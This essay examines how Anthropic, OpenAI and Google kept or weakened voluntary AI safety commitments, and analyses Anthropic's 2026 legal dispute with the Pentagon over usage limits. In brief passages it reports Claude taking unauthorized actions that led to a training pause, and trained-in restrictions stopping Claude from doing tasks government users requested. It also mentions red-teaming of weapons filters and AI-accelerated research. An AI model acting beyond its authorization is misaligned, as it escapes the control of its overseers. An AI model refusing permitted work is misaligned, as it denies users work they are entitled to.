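A company can seek profit and still be sincere about safety. The technology critic Molly White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a passage arguing that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company really believes that it alone takes the danger seriously enough. To outsiders, this can look both cynical and naive. The passage contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which had been divided by internal conflict. If this is right, sincerity helps the business, because employees who believe in their work argue less about it and leave less often. But sincere people can still be wrong, and a company convinced that only it can be trusted may excuse a great deal in its own conduct.

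A safety commitment can help whatever the company's motive for making it. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let other car makers use its patent. It then spent decades selling cars on its reputation for safety. Volvo's motives made no difference to how well the belts worked. Motive becomes important when the commercial reward disappears, because a company that kept its promise for the money will then break it.

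The positioning argument can also become impossible to disprove. If a critic calls a commitment empty when it costs a company little and an investment in reputation when it costs a lot, no conduct could count as sincere. The argument is useful only if critics can use it to predict something that a sincere company wouldn't do.

A company that restrains itself only for its reputation has no reason to hold back a model in secret, so an auditor who found several unannounced delays would have good evidence that the company's safety commitment was sincere. Holding back a model while a rival was already selling an equivalent one would also suggest sincerity, because a purely commercial company would be unlikely to accept the lost revenue. Waiting costs a company least when it is in the lead, and Anthropic restricted Mythos when it believed that its rivals were months behind.

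Researchers could also estimate what a safety reputation is worth by asking corporate buyers to choose between imaginary suppliers that differ in price, quality and safety record. If buyers would pay almost nothing extra for safety, B would be small and the positioning argument would be much weaker. Anthropic's records of lost sales would be better evidence because they would show how often a customer left because of a safeguard.

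The most useful evidence about Mythos would be the internal record of the decision. It would show whether executives saw the test results before or after they knew how many customers they had the computing power to serve, and whether the people who argued for waiting worked in safety or sales.

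## What happened to commitments that became costly

A safety commitment binds a company if the company keeps it even when that means losing money or market position. A promise that has never required such a loss is untested, however long the company has kept it. Withdrawing a promise before it falls due is more honest than breaking it in secret, but it protects the public no better.

The table lists six commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later weakened or dropped. The last column is partly inference, because none of the companies has said what keeping its promise would have cost.

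| Commitment | Original terms | Change | Stated reason | Cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pausing | September 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: promises to delay only in certain situations, such as having a lead | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace | Falling behind during a pause |
| Anthropic: planning ahead | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | March 2025: dropped | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | Waiting for the tests before building the next model |
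| Anthropic: security | Protect models against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | May 2025: also excepted other sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Theft by staff was a small part of the danger | Stricter controls on its own researchers |
| OpenAI: alignment research | July 2023: "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years | May 2024: dissolved the team that was to use it | None for the computing power | Chips it could use for products |
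| OpenAI: releases | December 2023: deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The risks depend on what rivals release | Losing customers to a less careful rival |
| Google: military and surveillance uses | June 2018: no weapons, and no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | February 2025: removed | Democracies should lead in AI | Defense and security contracts |

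### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the containment levels of biology laboratories. If tests showed that a model had reached the next level, Anthropic needed stricter safeguards before it could release that model or train a stronger one. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said this system "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

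People close to the policy remember its purpose differently. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him that it was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Someone who helped develop such policies has written that a large voluntary pause without regulation behind it was never a core goal. The policy's text supports the critic's account, because it did promise to stop under certain conditions.

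The first revisions were small. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses, including a round of tests that it had finished three days late. The new version of its safety policy doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made tests frequent at the expense of thoroughness. It also no longer required stricter safeguards automatically when a model became able to copy itself and survive without human help, only more tests and faster preparation.

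The security change of May 2025 is harder to defend, because Anthropic made it eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards. The company called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model into answering than from a stolen copy. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it applied, so it can't expect outsiders to assume that the argument came first. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

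### Goals in place of requirements

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that making unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The rewritten policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes as "not hard commitments". The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. An appendix lists the situations in which it still makes promises that depend on what its competitors do. In the table, "highly capable" models are roughly those that can dramatically speed up AI research.

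| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
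| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The 2023 promise covered the last of the four situations, which is probably the most dangerous and may also be common. Dario Amodei has written that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With rivals that close, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead, so the first promise will seldom apply.

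The rewrite also added some checks. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report in which it says whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. This gives the trustees a more direct say than they have over ordinary releases.

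Anthropic has met some of the new goals. In February it set out to build a system that would find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and even a company that does this honestly can still tend to choose goals that don't conflict with its next release.

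Anthropic released four more versions by July. The April versions clarified that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit, and let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, of 8 July, required that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, rather than everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely. The change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

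### The threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which was the policy's most important warning sign by the autumn. The threshold can be met if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. For example, if better chips and methods normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady.

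Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week later, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that METR saw a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

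On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

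Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if one of its models could dramatically accelerate AI research and its security wasn't strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Under the current policy, it must arrange an outside review if it heavily redacts its report, and it plans to keep detailed logs, test its models' motives and pursue ambitious security projects. Protection against the strongest states is now a recommendation for the industry. The old promise applied to the abilities of actual models, so it might not have forced a pause in November, but it would probably have become expensive soon.

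The expense would have been unusually large, because faster AI research is also Anthropic's goal. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the core of the business plan. On his reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

### OpenAI's and Google's changed promises

OpenAI promised the computing power when it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly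 turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI promised alignment work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so if its total later grew tenfold, keeping the promise would take only 2 percent of it. The four years it set for this run until July 2027, and it could in theory count alignment work elsewhere in the company. It has never published figures that would show whether it has kept the promise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their computing power, and gives a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. If OpenAI had disclosed this since 2023, the public could compare its spending of computing power with what it promised.

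OpenAI's clause about rivals is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite. Before relaxing a safeguard, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Its ordinary requirements otherwise stay in force. The weakness is that OpenAI alone decides whether it has met these conditions, and does so while losing business to that rival.

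Google adopted its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let that contract lapse. It also withdrew from the competition for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. Still, the pledge probably affected what Google was willing to sell.

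When Google removed the pledge in February 2025, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google executive James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI. The revised principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted international law, but they no longer list prohibited uses. Five months later, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That sum is small for Google, and Anthropic won a contract with the same maximum while keeping limits on military use. Google may have cared more about winning larger contracts later, or about no longer having to explain to officials what it wouldn't do.

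### Costs that companies did bear

Anthropic most clearly kept a costly RSP commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it wasn't certain that the model needed them. The safeguards include filters for questions about weapons. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of the filters increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 percent. The RSP's pause promise gave Anthropic a deadline for building these safeguards. Tech Trenches describes that promise as the only commitment in the policy that ever bound the company.

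Anthropic has also given up revenue. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which Amodei says cost several hundred million dollars. The ban also served Anthropic's commercial interests by keeping its models away from competitors. The company refused to lift two limits on military use, which later led to a dispute with the Pentagon. It also held Claude Mythos back from general sale.

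In 2026 safety work began to take people and time away from building models. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, according to Fortune (2026). That was about 3 percent of its staff at the time of its listing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped part of its AI work after its own security incidents and had since resumed most of it under new safeguards.

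On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off the first main stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models, and that the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security.

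The six-week delay in releasing a new model would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue over the following year, if revenue stops growing for those six weeks and otherwise continues to grow by $5.4 billion a quarter. The shares rose by about 8 percent that morning, adding roughly $130 billion to the company's value, but almost all of the gain was gone by Friday. Rumors of a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating, so the share price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

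No rule in the current RSP clearly required this delay, so it is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a cost for safety, but not that the company's written commitments bind them. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry.

### What the scorecards measure

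In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as outside testing, security and the labeling of AI-generated content. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and based the scores on what each company had publicly disclosed.

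The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also score zero. They concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can verify.

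OpenAI's first place doesn't contradict its record on the superalignment team, because the promise of computing power wasn't among the eight commitments. A large company could meet most of the eight without delaying a product, so a high score mainly shows that a company keeps its commitments when doing so requires little sacrifice.

The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies on their general conduct. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn is an early Anthropic investor, but the experts set the grades. The grades can't show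 whether a company keeps its promises, because a company that promised little and did a fair amount could outscore one that promised a lot and did slightly less.

### The argument against stopping alone

Companies defend these changes mainly by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone loses the lead to less careful ones. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic wants well-resourced developers in several countries to be able to stop together and check that the others have stopped, which is difficult because training a model is far easier to hide than a missile silo. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and calls pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

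A simple game shows the logic. A careful company and its rival can each continue or pause until their safeguards are ready. The first number in each cell is how good the result is for the careful company, and the second is how good it is for the rival. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Careful company continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

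The careful company does better by continuing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival continues. The rival has the same incentive, so both continue, although both would prefer to pause together. If the careful company keeps an unconditional promise to pause, the rival still continues, because it gets 4 rather than 3, and the careful company gets 0 instead of 1.

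A promise to pause only if the rival pauses works better here. If the rival believes the promise and each company can verify what the other is doing, the rival gets a payoff of 3 for pausing and 1 for continuing, so it pauses. This is the best argument for tying commitments to what competitors do, as Anthropic's appendix does.

The argument depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for pausing alone, which assumes that the careful company sees a lone pause as worse than both companies racing. Critics who think that each extra company speeds up the race would choose a higher number. If a lone pause is worth 2 to the careful company, it should pause when its rival continues, because racing is worth only 1.

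Some evidence supports the companies' view. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the race began anyway, and Anthropic lost its chance to reach consumers first. But Anthropic was then small and little known, so a pause by a market leader might have more effect. A company that paused indefinitely would lose its lead, while Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that its leaders think it can pause briefly without giving up its influence.

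### What the 2023 promise was worth

Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in September 2023, so the argument against stopping alone applied then too. The promise still brought benefits before the company ever had to pause. Mowshowitz credits it with prompting rivals' frameworks, and notes that California and New York later put the idea into law. It probably also helped Anthropic recruit people and win trust.

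Anthropic justified dropping the promise by pointing to the risk that a careful developer would stop while others raced ahead with weak safeguards, a situation that it concedes in the policy "has not yet arisen". Admitting early that it might not keep the promise was more honest than waiting for a crisis. But people who had relied on the promise learned that it would last only as long as Anthropic's leaders thought it wise, so it gave them little more assurance than they would have had without it.

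A promise is more reliable if its maker can't withdraw it quickly. Anthropic's board has to consult the trust before changing the RSP but doesn't need its consent, and it has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect. If the original policy had required a year's public notice of changes, the promise to pause would have stayed in force until February 2027. It would still have applied in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, and would have covered any model that crossed the threshold over the winter.

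## Whether a company's self-restraint gives it too much power

A company that keeps its safety commitments at great cost can still face the serious objection that it has too much power. If a few executives decide what people may do with the most capable AI, they are making choices that in a democracy belong to voters and the officials they elect. The argument has four premises.

1. Where no law settles how people may use a product, the company that sells it settles the question through its terms.
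2. Some of these questions, such as how closely a state may watch its citizens, are ones the public should decide.
3. The public did not elect the company's executives and can't remove them.
4. The more a society depends on the product, the harder it is to avoid the executives' decision.

If all four premises hold, public power moves to the executives as dependence grows, even if the executives use it wisely. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. A small-town printer who refuses political leaflets hardly affects an election, because the candidates can go to another printer. If one company owned every press in the country, the same refusal would decide who could campaign.

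The first premise covers two situations. The law may not address a use because nobody foresaw it, in which case the company is filling a gap. Or lawmakers may have considered the use and chosen to allow it, in which case the company's restraint is much harder to defend because it sets their decision aside, at least for the company's own customers.

### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman made an older version of this argument in a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". He argued that an executive who pursues social aims at the company's expense is spending other people's money, because shareholders get lower returns, customers pay higher prices, or employees earn less. Friedman considered this a tax, and the executive also decides how to spend the proceeds. In his view, taxing and spending for the public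 good are a government's job, so the executive becomes "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist" without being elected. One of his examples was a company that cuts pollution by more than the law requires or its own interests justify.

On this view, Amodei in effect taxed Anthropic's shareholders to fund his own foreign policy when the company gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

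Friedman's objection is weaker against Anthropic than against an ordinary company. He accepted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital or a school. Anthropic's shareholders bought into a public benefit corporation that had warned them it might give up revenue, so they have little basis for calling the lost revenue a tax imposed on them. Friedman also expected executives to respect "ethical custom" as well as the law, which leaves them some room to refuse work that most people think is wrong.

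In another respect, AI makes the objection stronger. Friedman was mostly worried about executives giving money away, which doesn't restrict what other people can do. An AI company that limits its product can prevent its customers, including governments, from doing something.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) worked with Anthropic under these limits for about two years and cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

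In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, American agencies can often buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into a file on everybody. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

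Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the military. Or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

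Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the private-power argument, accusing Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and writing that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces.

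The Pentagon said it didn't want to do what Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have barely restricted the military. The disagreement was probably about who would decide in doubtful cases, such as whether combining purchased records counts as mass surveillance, and what would happen if officials later changed their minds.

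### Two labels and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person", with or without a bad motive, as the appeals court read it |
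| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | An expected government appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also its negotiator with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's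 Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The exclusion continued after the ruling because the second designation was still in force. A week later Michael confirmed that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported.

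Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that appeals court judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They reasoned that Anthropic could keep limiting how the military uses Claude, because it trains its restrictions into each new version and the military will need new versions. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

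Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and subversion, and thought it was never meant to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat.

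Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. Their explanations of why the government acted are harder to reconcile, since the same officials made both decisions at the same time. Lin's explanation fits the public posts and Michael's email better. But the refusal came first, and without it there would probably have been no public quarrel for the government to punish.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing. Since 2018 the full court has reversed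 rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

The contract Anthropic risked was worth up to $200 million over two years, a little more than the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was far more dangerous to the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power and sell its models, but they also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott.

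The ban did some harm before Lin suspended it on 26 March. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. A partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defense-related revenue by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

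After the suspension, the administration removed the labels covered by Lin's order and allowed government employees to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the other designation remained, and MeriTalk reported in April that this designation stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says that the Pentagon also canceled its own contracts with the company, but government lawyers argued to Lin that nobody had yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

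The September ruling may have effects beyond defense work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude in its accounts department might find it easier to drop the model than to prove that it isn't used for defense work.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, and its valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the listing. The publicity probably helped at first, since Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps just after the ban. Nobody can say how much of the later growth came from the dispute, but better models and demand from programmers are more likely causes. The government cited the growth as evidence that its actions had done no harm, but Lin gave this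 little weight because her order had been protecting the company at the time.

When Anthropic refused in February, it risked billions of dollars to keep two limits. Most of the feared losses never came, but Anthropic couldn't have known that at the time, so the refusal is still a costly signal.

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, stated its position well. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. A company that sells a missile has no say over where the army fires it. An army that has built its plans around a model also can't replace it quickly. Axios' *Government doubles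 down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might cut off access because of the company's "ideological" views.

Anthropic had much less control than this suggests. The limits existed only in its contracts. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model that the military was already running, and government lawyers eventually stopped arguing that it could. If Anthropic had learned of a violation, it could have complained, sued, or declined to supply the next version. The Pentagon had also worked under these limits from the start and was the one asking to change them, so Anthropic had not suddenly imposed conditions on a military that depended on it.

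Some evidence supports the Pentagon's concern. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander might still wonder whether it would object to the next one.

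The closest thing to a veto was an exception that Anthropic offered. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it gave the company more power than a flat refusal would have. Commanders can plan around a fixed limit, whereas an exception that depends on a phone call makes an executive part of the military decision.

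### Buying elsewhere

Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the appeals judges that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Hegseth had made nearly the same point when he said he had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's refusal could not stop the military from doing anything lawful, so it was not a veto. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

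This reply depends on how many suppliers there are and how independently they decide. Suppose each supplier has a one-in-three chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. Two suppliers would both refuse one time in nine, and five would all refuse one time in 243. When there is only one supplier, its refusal is final. In 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, and Ukraine had no comparable network to turn to.

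Companies don't decide independently, though. By 2016 more than 20 drug makers had barred the use of their products in executions, and when Pfizer joined them, American states lost their last open-market source of approved drugs for lethal injection. Some states postponed executions, and others turned to secret suppliers or different methods. Many people approve of this, but together the drug makers obstructed a punishment that voters in those states had kept, even though no single company was close to having a monopoly. AI researchers move between a handful of companies and share many views, so their employers could easily end up with similar limits.

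Rivals' products also have to be good enough to replace the company's own. In April 2026, while one part of the government was defending the label in court, others were working out how to use Claude Mythos, for which they had no equal substitute. Anthropic expected competitors to catch up within about a year, so its power over access to such abilities would probably be short-lived.

The public's other remedy is legislation. Congress could prohibit autonomous weapons, authorize them, or require AI developers to serve the military on standard terms. The law has long imposed a duty to serve on railroads and telephone companies, partly because their customers often had nowhere else to go. In February 2026 four American developers held Pentagon contracts of the same maximum size, so the case for such a duty on Anthropic was weak. It would be much stronger if only one company had a model the military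 needed.

The appeals ruling makes the right to refuse less secure, because the government can do more than take its business elsewhere. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, criticized the ruling for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Having five suppliers protects the government's choices, but it does not leave suppliers free to refuse if officials can punish every one that does.

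Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Those two officials have a much better claim to speak for the public than Amodei does. But Congress and the courts also act for the public and exist partly to limit what a president may do to citizens, so a company that defers to the secretary is not necessarily deferring to the voters.

### Access lists and founders' votes

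Anthropic arguably exercised more power when it chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview than when it refused the Pentagon. It briefed senior officials first but drew up the list of users itself. A regional hospital left off the list had to keep running software with flaws that others could now find. The hospital had no right to appeal and, unlike the Pentagon, no way to put pressure on the company.

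Someone had to choose who got the model, because releasing it to everyone would have given it to attackers too. A government could have made the list instead. But governments sometimes keep software flaws secret so that their own hackers can use them, so a government's list might not have served the public any better. Published criteria and an outside body to hear appeals would have reduced Anthropic's discretion without giving attackers access.

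The founders' voting control strengthens the argument in one way. Friedman's executives at least answered to owners who could fire them, but Anthropic's founders can outvote the other shareholders. The public elects neither the founders nor the trustees who choose most of the board. Giving shareholders more power wouldn't solve this, because they would vote in proportion to their shares and most citizens would have no vote.

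### The power of a company without limits

Defenders of self-restraint reply that a company with no limits has just as much power. Suppose two companies sell equally good models, one with Anthropic's two limits and one with none. Either could add or remove limits in its next contract. The second company's executives are also unelected, and they too have made a decision about surveillance and weapons by choosing to allow whatever the law allows.

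The reply is right that the power comes from having a model that others need. But a company without limits lets the customer decide how to use the model, while a company with limits makes part of that decision itself. If the customer is an elected government acting within the law, voters can at least remove the people who decide, whereas a private security firm or a foreign dictatorship is no more accountable than the seller. The private-power argument is therefore strongest against a company that restricts its own democratic government, and much weaker against limits on other customers.

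Surveillance is a difficult case even when the government is democratic, because voters can't punish officials for a program they don't know about. In the past, a government that wanted to watch everyone needed thousands of people to read the files, and some of them might have refused or talked to a journalist. That check disappears if a model does their work. A company can restore part of it by refusing to supply the model, but this is a poor substitute because it depends on the conscience of a few executives and works only if no rival takes the contract.

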